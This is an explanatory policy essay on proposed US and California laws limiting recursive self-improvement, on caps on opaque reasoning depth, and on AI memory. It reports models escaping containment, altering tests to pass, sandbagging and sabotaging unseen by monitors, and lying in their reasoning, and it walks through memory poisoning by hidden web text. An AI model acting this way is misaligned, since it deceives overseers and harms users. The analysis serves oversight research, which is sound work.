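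The bill sets a lower threshold for "superintelligence" than the usual meaning, which is AI far more capable than any person. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, the definition includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The words about easy modification could matter a great deal, since the coding agent's score more than doubled without a change to its underlying model.

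The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", even for use inside a company. It defines such a characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face forced dissolution, commonly called the "corporate death penalty".

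The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. According to Reason, Casar said on a podcast in November that a shorter "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republican support. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill.

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act targets self-improvement more directly. Khanna, who planned to introduce the bill, gave CNBC a summary in late September. According to Stan's (2026) description of that summary in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve. It would also ban models that, without human involvement, alter their "core objectives" or the controls that contain them and shut them down. Both bans would stay in force until the federal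 government had safeguards in place and a new agency had approved the activity.

The same agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory. Employees would face criminal penalties if they disabled safeguards, logging, containment or kill switches, or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Prosecutors could prove these specific acts more easily than a system's potential to become superintelligent.

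In Britain, too, a bill would ban superintelligent AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). A ban on superintelligence alone limits what a system can do. It leaves self-improvement legal as long as the resulting system stays below superintelligence, so a regulator would have to decide in advance whether the next round of improvement might cross that threshold.

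### California's speed limits

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations in November that included a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes such self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its successor "without human input". Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation.

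State senators introduced their own bills on 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session. Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would limit self-improvement rather than ban it. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that companies could devote to AI systems that build more capable successors. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. Becker expects the bill to apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, which he did not name.

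Developers would publish monthly reports showing how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would verify the reports, but Becker has not yet worked out how much this would cost.

Press accounts differ on when the limits would begin. A second article, The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), reports that the office's power would depend on a finding that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, delay internal use of new models, or require a company to devote a percentage of its computing power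 to reducing risk. If the finding is a precondition, the bill would not slow research until an official was willing to make that finding.

Another state senator, Jerry McNerney, proposed a pause on developing recursive self-improvement technology. A separate McNerney bill would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. The bills' supporters presented the pause as part of a package that also includes emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

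None of the federal or California proposals was law in early December.

### Do the definitions fit?

The proposals apply differently to the three kinds of self-improvement. The table is based on the published definitions and summaries, and the final wording of a law could change the answers.

| Proposal | A model changes its own weights | An agent rewrites its scaffold | AI develops its successor |
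|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Only if the system has a listed trait | Probably, if the agent can improve AI agents in general | Yes |
| Khanna | Yes, if each improvement helps produce the next | Unclear if the model itself stays the same | Unclear, because the successor is a different model |
| Becker | Not directly | Not directly | Yes, above a limit |
| Newsom | No | No | Yes, if people have no input |

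Khanna's summary best fits literal self-improvement, the kind that matters least in his argument about extinction. If the law banned only "models that recursively self-improve", a company could argue that its old model never improved and only wrote the code for a new one. To prevent this, the law would have to mention successor models explicitly.

The scaffold causes a similar problem. A company could rewrite the program around a model a hundred times and truthfully report that the model had not changed. A definition that covered whole systems, including their instructions and tools, would prevent this. But it would also cover the travel assistant that adds a line to its standing instructions about which booking site to try first, and few people would want its developer imprisoned for that.

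### Why supporters want a ban

Supporters of these bans mainly worry that each improvement could speed up the next. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what might happen once AI can fully automate AI research. A company could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Better training methods, data and scaffolds would then make the automated researchers more capable, and software can improve without the delay of building new factories.

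Progress would keep accelerating only if the gains from better researchers outweighed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and systems that are twice as capable do twice as much of it each month. If doubling the total research ever done makes AI four times as capable, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. If AI becomes only twice as capable when total research quadruples, each doubling takes longer than the last.

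| Doubling of capability | Twice the research makes AI four times as capable | Four times the research makes AI twice as capable |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 96 months |

This is only an illustration. Real experiments need chips, and a shortage could slow progress even if good ideas were plentiful. But if the first column is right, a regulator who waited to find out might have very little time left to act. By the fourth doubling, a six-month review would finish after the systems under review were out of date.

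That is a good reason to have the power to slow research before anyone proves it is dangerous. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a safety research firm, said that using AI to train new AI speeds up both the technology and its dangers, according to The San Francisco Focal. Newsom's recommendations also warn that people could stop understanding how AI development works and lose control of it.

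In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) calls on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done", a proposal he attributes to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. He argues that companies can't be trusted to police themselves. He also wants governments to invest in technology for verifying how chips are used, so that the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a future agreement.

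A national ban without an international agreement could move the research to other countries. Sanders, Casar and Khanna all include international agreements and export controls in their plans for this reason. A temporary American limit could still delay self-improving AI if American companies were well ahead, but this argument would be weaker if their lead were smaller.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and co-founders, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Representative Whitesides, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. This is strong evidence that people close to the research want to be able to slow it down, but the signatories did not ask for an immediate ban.

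Recent accidents are only partly relevant to a ban on self-improvement, because they suggest that companies have trouble containing the models they already have. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over experimental models that allegedly escaped its control and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. A ban on self-improvement would not by itself have secured OpenAI's test environments, although slower development might have given its engineers more time to do so.

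### Would the Sanders bill ban today's AI?

Schlangen (2026), writing in Reason, objects that the Sanders bill would make systems illegal for what they might lead to, including systems already in use. He points out that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. The ban relies instead on a list of precursor traits. In their own press release, the sponsors claimed that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers by getting around restrictions, both of which are on the list.

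The wording mostly supports him. The first trait requires a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, so a system that automates the research would be illegal even if it didn't speed the research up much. If "greatly" does matter, METR's estimate of a doubling, mostly due to AI, would be a strong argument that Anthropic's models qualify.

The sponsors could reply that "automate the process" of AI research means carrying out the whole process, from choosing the question to training the new model. A model that writes most of the code but relies on people to direct the work would then be legal, unless it greatly accelerated the research. A court might accept this reading, but the sponsors' press release makes it harder to defend. Engineers who relied on it would be taking a considerable risk, because the criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations.

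Schlangen treats the bill's breadth as a mistake, though its sponsors may see it as part of the purpose, since they want to pause advanced AI development anyway. But the pause would end once a regulator had written its rules, and the ban on precursor traits is separate from it. If that ban covers present models, the regulator might have nothing left to approve.

The bill also applies to what a system can do rather than how people use it. A hospital that uses a model to write letters to patients would possess a system with a banned trait if the model could also design training experiments for a new AI, even if nobody there asked it to do research. A coding standard that bans malloc still leaves programmers other ways to store a message. It is much harder to remove a general model's ability to do AI research without also removing its ability to write other software.

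Such a ban would also hinder safety research. A model that searches for flaws in another model, or writes software to monitor it, is doing AI research, and the trait as quoted has no exception for such work.

### Where could the line go?

AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a law that banned all AI help with building AI would stop everyday work, including minor corrections to a spreadsheet of test results. Such a law would be simple to state but hard to enforce, because an engineer could break it by using a chatbot on a private laptop. A workable law has to allow some kinds or amounts of help and forbid others.

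By contrast, the phrase "without human input" would make a ban very narrow. If a model planned the next training run, wrote the code and checked the results, and an engineer spent ten minutes each morning pressing "approve", the company could claim to comply because there was some human input. METR found its doubling at a company where people still take part in research, so this definition would miss the acceleration that has already happened.

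A stricter version could specify which decisions people must make. For example, a named researcher might have to choose each large training run, record the reasons and be able to explain the main changes to an inspector. This would be a process-based rule, and the researcher might still accept whatever the model recommended. But an inspector could find out by interviewing the researcher whether anyone understood the run before it started.

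Evaluators can measure the computing power that Becker's cap limits, but they have to agree on what to count. A company with 100,000 chips and a cap of 10% might use 5,000 chips to run AI researchers and 40,000 for the experiments they design. If only the chips running the researchers count, the company uses 5% and complies. If the experiments count too, it uses 45% and must stop most of them.

A cap set as a share of a company's chips also allows more chips as the company grows. If the company went from 100,000 chips to 200,000, a 10% cap would allow 20,000 instead of 10,000. And if engineers found a way to run the AI researchers with half the computing power, the company could run twice as many on the same chips. Officials could correct for this in quarterly reviews if they noticed the change and lowered the cap soon enough.

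Unlike the cap, the waiting period in Becker's bill usefully guarantees a minimum delay before each new model can contribute to research, however fast that research becomes. Suppose it takes six months to build each new model with the help of the last, and the law requires a two-month wait before the new model can help with the next. The cycle then takes eight months, a third longer than it would without the wait. If AI later cuts the building time to one month, the cycle takes three months instead of one.

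An inspector would mainly need dates and records of internal use to enforce the wait. It would be harder to decide when a model is new. Developers save many versions during training, and a company might call a much more capable model an update to the old one. If every change in the weights started a new wait, even a small safety correction would take two months to reach the company's own researchers. The law could instead start a new wait only after a measured gain in capability, but then its enforcement would depend on tests. The company could also keep using the previous model for research during the wait, so the rule would only slow the loop.

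A limit based on the rate of progress would allow any amount of AI help as long as capabilities did not grow too quickly. Becker's bill appears to use the rate as a trigger, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would let the federal government limit the rate. Both need a reliable way to measure acceleration. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would have NIST, the federal standards agency, track AI self-improvement without banning it. That would be a useful first step, but it would not slow a company whose models were already improving too fast.

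The part of Khanna's proposal about containment and shutdown controls comes closest to a coding standard's ban on a risky construct. Engineers can keep these controls in separate files and deny agents permission to change them. An inspector can then check the permissions without deciding how much AI help is too much. Such a rule would forbid the kind of change the coding agent made when it removed the researchers' markers, but would still let AI write ordinary research code.

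The ban on changing "core objectives" is harder to apply, because a model's objectives may depend on its weights as well as its written instructions. Nobody can list those objectives by reading the weights. The rule also would not clearly cover an AI that trained a successor with different objectives, since the first model's objectives would not have changed.

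## Limits on reasoning that people cannot read

A limit on latent reasoning is the closest to a coding rule of the limits proposed for frontier AI, because it concerns the structure of the network. Engineers can calculate from a model's design, before they train it, how much work it could do between one readable word and the next. Supporters of a limit want to keep that amount small so that people can still monitor a model through its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer.

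A model's written chain of thought can be valuable evidence. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes a model that wrote that it intended to "fudge" a software test, then altered the test instead of making the code work.

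### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Most frontier models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer does arithmetic on these lists and passes the results up to the next layer. After the top layer, the model outputs one token, adds it to the text and starts again from the bottom layer.

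Each layer of a model can use what lower layers worked out for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers worked out. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes it down, so a long calculation in which each step depends on the last has to pass through text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, uses this argument to explain why a model has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks.

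A recurrent design removes the restriction by feeding numbers from a higher layer back into a lower one, so the model can take another step without writing anything. These numbers can also carry far more information than a token, but people can't read them directly. In one test model, a token is one of about 152,000 possibilities, while each layer passes on 2,048 numbers.

### From COCONUT to Astra

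Researchers at Meta described an early version, COCONUT, in 2024. It fed the final list of numbers back into the first layer as its next "thought" instead of writing a token. Looped transformers, an older idea that researchers scaled up in 2025, repeat some or all of their layers several times before writing each token.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a method that trains a model to reason in invented tokens with no meaning in any human language. The researchers are most concerned about scaled-up versions of the full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026 that can pass internal numbers, alongside the text, from step to step through its whole context window.

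Written reasoning was still the usual approach in late 2026, but one leading model may have moved away from it slightly. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the technology publication The Information reported that part of the model was a looped transformer. Looping can make a model considerably cheaper to run, according to Kahn. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for latent reasoning.)

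Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its leading model in 2023. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Pachocki and Greenblatt had both co-written the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report how well people can monitor their models.

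Pachocki's answer rules out a design that loops hundreds of times, but it still allows a significant increase in depth. Open models have grown little deeper since GPT-4, and Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's other models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They estimate that even doubling the depth would normally take years.

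### Counting the steps

Pachocki was comparing opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of calculation a model can do without passing through something people can read. Six months earlier, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) had defined it precisely in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

To measure it, the three Google DeepMind researchers break a network into simple operations with at most two inputs each and count only those that have to wait for one another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three steps, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of the results, then the last pair.

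Their smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies a simple function to each result, which takes two steps. The second layer multiplies, adds the four products in two rounds and applies the function again, which takes four steps. The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add, so the total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

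They then did the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Weights | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Longer texts add even less depth, since doubling the length adds only 20 steps in the largest model. Developers can therefore make ordinary transformers much bigger without giving them much more room for hidden step-by-step reasoning.

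These figures are upper bounds because a model's depth is defined as that of the shallowest reasonably sized set of operations that produces the same outputs, and there is no practical way to be sure of finding that set. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates an upper bound in seconds from the design alone. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand.

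The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and 11,268 for a Gemma model that uses a similar number of weights per token. The researchers concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. They tested theirs on a shorter text, of 512 tokens, but by their formula that would lower the Gemma figure by only about 130. A bigger concern is that their model had just 28 layers, which may explain the result more than the use of experts does.

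### The same 80 layers, looped 500 times

Suppose the travel assistant's model has 80 layers and is used to choose a flight to Lisbon. An ordinary version passes through the layers once before each token, while a looped version passes through them 500 times before it produces its first token.

Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for the depth of a standard transformer, in which L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens:

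depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

If d is 8,192 (2^13) and S is 131,072 (2^17), each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps.

| | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 80 | 80 |
| Passes before any text appears | 1 | 500 |
| Layers of work between readable tokens | 80 | 40,000 |
| Approximate depth | 6,880 | 3,440,000 |

The ordinary model can also do 40,000 layers of work, but it has to write 500 tokens to do so. People can read that text, which fills most of a page and might include a remark that the 9:40 flight pays the travel firm the highest commission. The looped model could do as much work and write only the flight number.

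According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model with written reasoning has a depth above 17,000. The looped model would be about 200 times as deep as the deepest of them. But depth measures only what a design makes possible. The looped model might use its 500 passes poorly, and a shallow model can still do some planning in a single pass.

### When does text count as readable?

Any depth calculation depends on which points count as readable. If COCONUT's "thoughts" counted, its depth would be about the same as an ordinary model's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at a given point. The other is to ask whether training taught the model to produce something like human writing there. They acknowledge that both require judgement.

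With Redwood Research's version, a company can answer the question from the design and training plan before it trains the model. To count as readable, a model's intermediate text must meet three conditions. The model must have learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, including computer code. The text must use only tokens whose meanings the model learned that way, apart from a few markers with a clear purpose. And the developer must not have altered the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data. Sheffield and colleagues also fix the size of the numbers and the maximum number of operations in the calculation, to make the results easier to compare.

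The last condition closes a loophole. A developer could train a translator that turns a model's internal numbers into long passages of text and back again, and put it between the reasoning steps. Everything would then pass through text, but the words would only be a container for the numbers. It would be much like a programmer who obeys a ban on malloc by writing a private copy of it. Redwood Research counts this design as deep, and classifies others as follows:

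| Design | Effect on depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning, however long | None |
| Written reasoning that becomes garbled during normal training | None |
| All layers repeated k times for each token | Multiplied by k |
| COCONUT with 1,000 reasoning steps | Multiplied by 1,000 |
| Reasoning in invented tokens | Multiplied by the number of steps |
| Memory that stores internal numbers | Grows with the longest chain of stored memories |

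The second row is deliberate, because nobody can tell before training whether a model's text will become garbled. But a model can therefore have low depth even when nobody can follow its reasoning. The measure can also make a model look worse than it is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, scores high because it contains long chains of very small calculations. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition.

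### Disclosure, caps, agreements and bans

The mildest option is to make companies report depth without limiting it. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks them to publish independently verified depth figures for every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. To protect trade secrets, a company could report depth as a multiple of a known open model's, and the outside verifier could rely on interviews and a channel for whistleblowers instead of seeing the design.

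Redwood also wants outside experts to review the evidence on how well people can monitor these models, perhaps every six months, and each company to publish a policy on how it will trade performance against readable reasoning. Such reports would have shown how much deeper Astra was than earlier models, which was the main factual question about it. But disclosure doesn't stop a company from releasing a model that is harder to monitor. OpenAI announced that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor on the day it released the model.

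A numerical cap would set a maximum depth. With a cap of 20,000, the 80-layer model could run its layers twice for each token (a depth of 13,760) but not three times (20,640). A cap is better than a ban on looping because, as Sheffield and colleagues point out, 60 layers run twice can be as deep as an ordinary stack of 120.

A cap would need careful wording, because the available calculations give only upper bounds on a model's depth. A result below the cap proves that the model complies, but a result above it doesn't prove a violation, since someone might find a shallower set of operations that does the same job. The rule should therefore require the developer to produce a calculation below the cap, instead of requiring an inspector to prove that the true depth is above it. Programmers already accept this kind of burden when they write code conservatively so that a tool can check it.

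The third option is an agreement among developers. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report about Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". But developers had not agreed how much looping would cross that line, so OpenAI could answer that it had used only a limited amount. A written agreement with a numerical limit would at least let outsiders see who had broken it. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

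Delaney and colleagues call this a coordination problem. Every developer might prefer that AI reasoning stay readable, but none wants to lose customers to a rival that gives up readability. They think the right choice among voluntary, national and international measures depends on the "monitorability tax", the overall cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable. If looping saved a fifth of computing costs, a company that spent $10 billion a year on running its models would give up $2 billion a year by avoiding it. Few companies would keep a voluntary promise for long at that price, though many might if the saving were 1%.

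A legal ban would bind every company within a country's reach. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) give a reason to involve the law. They argue that advances in AI must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. A ban would have to cover models used internally, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal. It would also need exceptions. For example, Redwood excludes specialised systems such as image generators from its reporting scheme, because a deep image generator can't plan a cyberattack.

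Disclosure is worth requiring now, because it takes little effort and nobody outside the companies knows how deep their models are. A cap well above today's depths would also burden companies little for now, since it would forbid only designs they do not yet depend on. It will become harder to impose once they have built their products around such designs.

### Low depth does not make reasoning honest

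The main objection to limiting depth is that shallow models can also become hard to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

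People disagree about how much Astra's design contributed to the decline. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 position paper and by then an OpenAI researcher, attributed the decline to greater intelligence, not "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but think greater depth could have contributed significantly.

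Later research by OpenAI suggests that both explanations could be partly right. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, as does making it better at predicting text, which is the basic aim of its early training. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what it writes. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that better text prediction consistently goes with more unwritten reasoning.

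A fixed cap can prevent a sudden jump in hidden reasoning but not a gradual increase, since a later model could do more hidden reasoning at the same depth. Regulators could lower the cap, but not far, because an ordinary transformer needs many layers to work well.

Training can also make written reasoning less honest. Google examined a small experimental training run that put direct pressure on a model's chain of thought. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The model's reasoning omitted 11.2% of its attempts to cheat at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without that pressure, the share stayed about the same. The rise therefore came from the training method, which a limit on depth would not change.

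In other cases, the writing drifts into a private shorthand. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* describes how o3, an older OpenAI model, used phrases such as "synergy customizing illusions" in its chain of thought as it decided to lie about scientific data. A rule could require legible English, but Redwood Research weakly opposes this because companies might then train models to write tidy reasoning that no longer reflects how the models reach their answers.

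These problems may have remedies other than a limit on design. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's final output. Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues tested it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, and monitoring improved for all three. Those were experimental models, so the method may work less well on a frontier model that has learned to hide information in pursuit of its own goals.

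Depth still matters. If a shallow model's written reasoning is misleading, researchers can compare it with what the model does and change how they train the model. A model that does 40,000 layers of work between tokens may leave them no text to examine. Low depth makes readable reasoning more likely but does not guarantee it.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal numbers mean, could eventually make the limit unnecessary. Google DeepMind researchers argue that they can often understand the internal numbers that DiffusionGemma carries from step to step as it revises its text. Redwood Research thinks such methods are unlikely to fully replace written reasoning and expects them to work less well on larger models. To allow for progress in interpretability, a limit could expire on a set date unless regulators renewed it.

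### Testing oversight instead of design

A rival proposal would let a company use a model of any design, as long as monitors could catch it when it tried to do something harmful. The monitors could read its reasoning, watch its actions or examine its internal numbers. This outcome-based rule would cover every cause of poor monitoring, including the ones that a depth cap misses.

Redwood's proposal outlines how such a test could work. A model gets an ordinary task, such as maintaining a server, along with a secret harmful one. Testers help it do the harmful task covertly, first with a simple instruction, then with improved instructions, and finally with training. The model is easier to monitor if it can't finish the secret task without getting caught.

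A strict version of this rule might have blocked Astra, which sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests of this kind. OpenAI has said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but did not explain how it would define the limit, according to Gizmodo.

The test results depend on how hard the testers try to get a model to fool its monitor. Almost any model might learn to do so with enough training, while a single request might reveal nothing. The company also gets the results after it has paid for the model, when its staff have reason to interpret them generously. The tests cover only the kinds of sabotage that the testers thought to include. A depth limit avoids these problems because a company can apply it before training begins, when changing the design is still cheap.

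The two approaches would work well together. Redwood suggests that each company say in advance which designs it considers risky and what test results would persuade it that such a design is safe to monitor. A regulator could turn this into a rule by requiring developers to show on a smaller prototype that oversight still works before they exceed a set depth. That would resemble a MISRA deviation. Models below the limit would still need testing, because Astra could sometimes evade its monitors even though its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

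## Limits on what an AI system can remember

A cap on depth limits how much a model can compute between readable words, but not what an assistant keeps in persistent memory from one conversation to the next. California has passed a law that will switch this memory off by default for most children. The parents of a teenager who died are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's memory and other features.

### What "unbounded memory" could mean

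A ban on unbounded memory could refer to the context window, to stored notes or to the weights.

| Form of memory | What limits it | How long it lasts | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | A fixed number of tokens | Usually until the session ends | Yes |
| Stored notes | Disk space | Until someone deletes them | Yes, if they are text |
| Weights that change through online learning | The number of weights | Until later training overwrites it | No |

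Only the notes have no practical limit, because a company can store more of them by buying more disks. A longer context window still has a limit, and a network with a fixed number of weights can store only a limited amount of information.

### How a note gets back to the model

*MemoryDojo* (2026), which introduces a test of attacks on agents' memory, describes the process formally. The store starts empty, and M_t stands for its contents after session t. Before each session, the scaffold looks up whatever seems relevant:

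c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the user's request, ρ is the search method, and c_t is the material that the search returns.

Suppose a customer tells the travel assistant in her first session that she likes an aisle seat and hates early flights. When the session ends, the scaffold prompts the model to pick out facts worth keeping and saves "aisle seat, no early departures" in a file. A month later she asks for a flight to Porto. The scaffold searches the file, finds the note and pastes it above her new message. The model processes the note like any other text and chooses an aisle seat on the 11:15.

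A rule could apply to saving conversations or to pasting them back, with different results. If the firm saves every conversation but never pastes any of them back, the customer has a privacy problem, but the assistant has no memory of her.

### What a writable file adds in theory

A machine with a fixed number of possible states, which computer scientists call a finite automaton, can't do some simple jobs, such as checking that a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets. The machine has to keep count, and with only 1,000 states it will lose count if the row is long enough. If it can add and remove tally marks in a file, it can check a row of any length.

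Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a language model is a finite automaton if it always gives the same answer to the same text and accepts only texts up to a fixed length. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the number of possible full-length texts is finite, though it has about 21,000 digits.

Schuurmans then connected a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to a simple memory that it could read and write, without changing the model's weights. He showed that the combination could simulate a universal Turing machine, which can in principle carry out any computation a computer can.

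A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a table of instructions. The one Schuurmans chose has 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. In state A, for example, it leaves the symbol unchanged and moves one step right, then switches to state B if it read a 0 or stays in state A if it read a 1.

In Schuurmans's system, the store holds the tape, the position of the head and a prompt for each state. The scaffold fetches the prompt for the current state, inserts the current symbol and sends the result to the model. The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next prompt to use. The scaffold saves these and repeats the cycle until the next instruction is "halt". There are only 30 combinations of state and symbol, so Schuurmans could prove the simulation was exact by checking the model's replies to a small set of prompts.

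A ban on memory inside the network would achieve little if the system could still write a file and read it later. Even if engineers froze the weights, capped the network's depth and shortened the context window to a few pages, the system could in principle carry out any computation, one small step at a time.

The result holds only in principle, because it requires unlimited storage, which no real computer has. A regulator could make the system a finite automaton again by capping the file at 10,000 bytes, but a 10,000-byte file has 2^80,000 possible contents, so the cap would restore the theoretical limit without restricting much in practice. The model was also following a program that Schuurmans had written, so his proof doesn't show that a model with a notebook would use it to pursue plans of its own.

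A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), describes the earlier result as weaker because it needed separate software to manage the exchange between the model and the store. It also finds that a model can do without the store if the text it generates can grow without limit, because that text can serve as its memory.

A ban on computational universality would therefore be a poor legal rule. It would have to forbid every way a system's output can become its later input, which would rule out agents, since an agent is a model running in such a loop. A more useful rule would allow plain-text notes and restrict stores of internal numbers, which Redwood Research already counts towards a model's depth. Inspectors could then at least read what the system had saved.

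### Planted memories

Anything that can add a false note to the file can influence later sessions. Suppose the customer asks the assistant to summarise a hotel's web page, and the page contains white text on a white background stating that she wants all hotels booked through Site X without comparing prices. The assistant saves this as one of her preferences. Three weeks later she asks for a room in Porto, the scaffold retrieves the note, and the assistant books through Site X at whatever price it charges. By then the hotel's page is no longer in the context window, so a filter that checked only the current session's web pages would find nothing wrong.

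*Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes sleeper memory poisoning, in which an attacker's text causes an AI system to store invented facts about a user. The paper's general-purpose attack texts worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The false memories could affect later behaviour when they became relevant, especially in agents that use tools. Instructing the models to be careful worked inconsistently, both across models and against attackers who adapted to the instructions.

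The same researchers had more success with probes, which are simple detectors they trained to distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones using the models' internal numbers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99. When the researchers transferred what a probe had learned to a different model, the score fell to between 0.74 and 0.85 with one method and to about 0.5 with another. A travel firm that rents its model from another company usually can't see the internal numbers, so only the model's developer could use this defence.

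### Flattery from accurate notes

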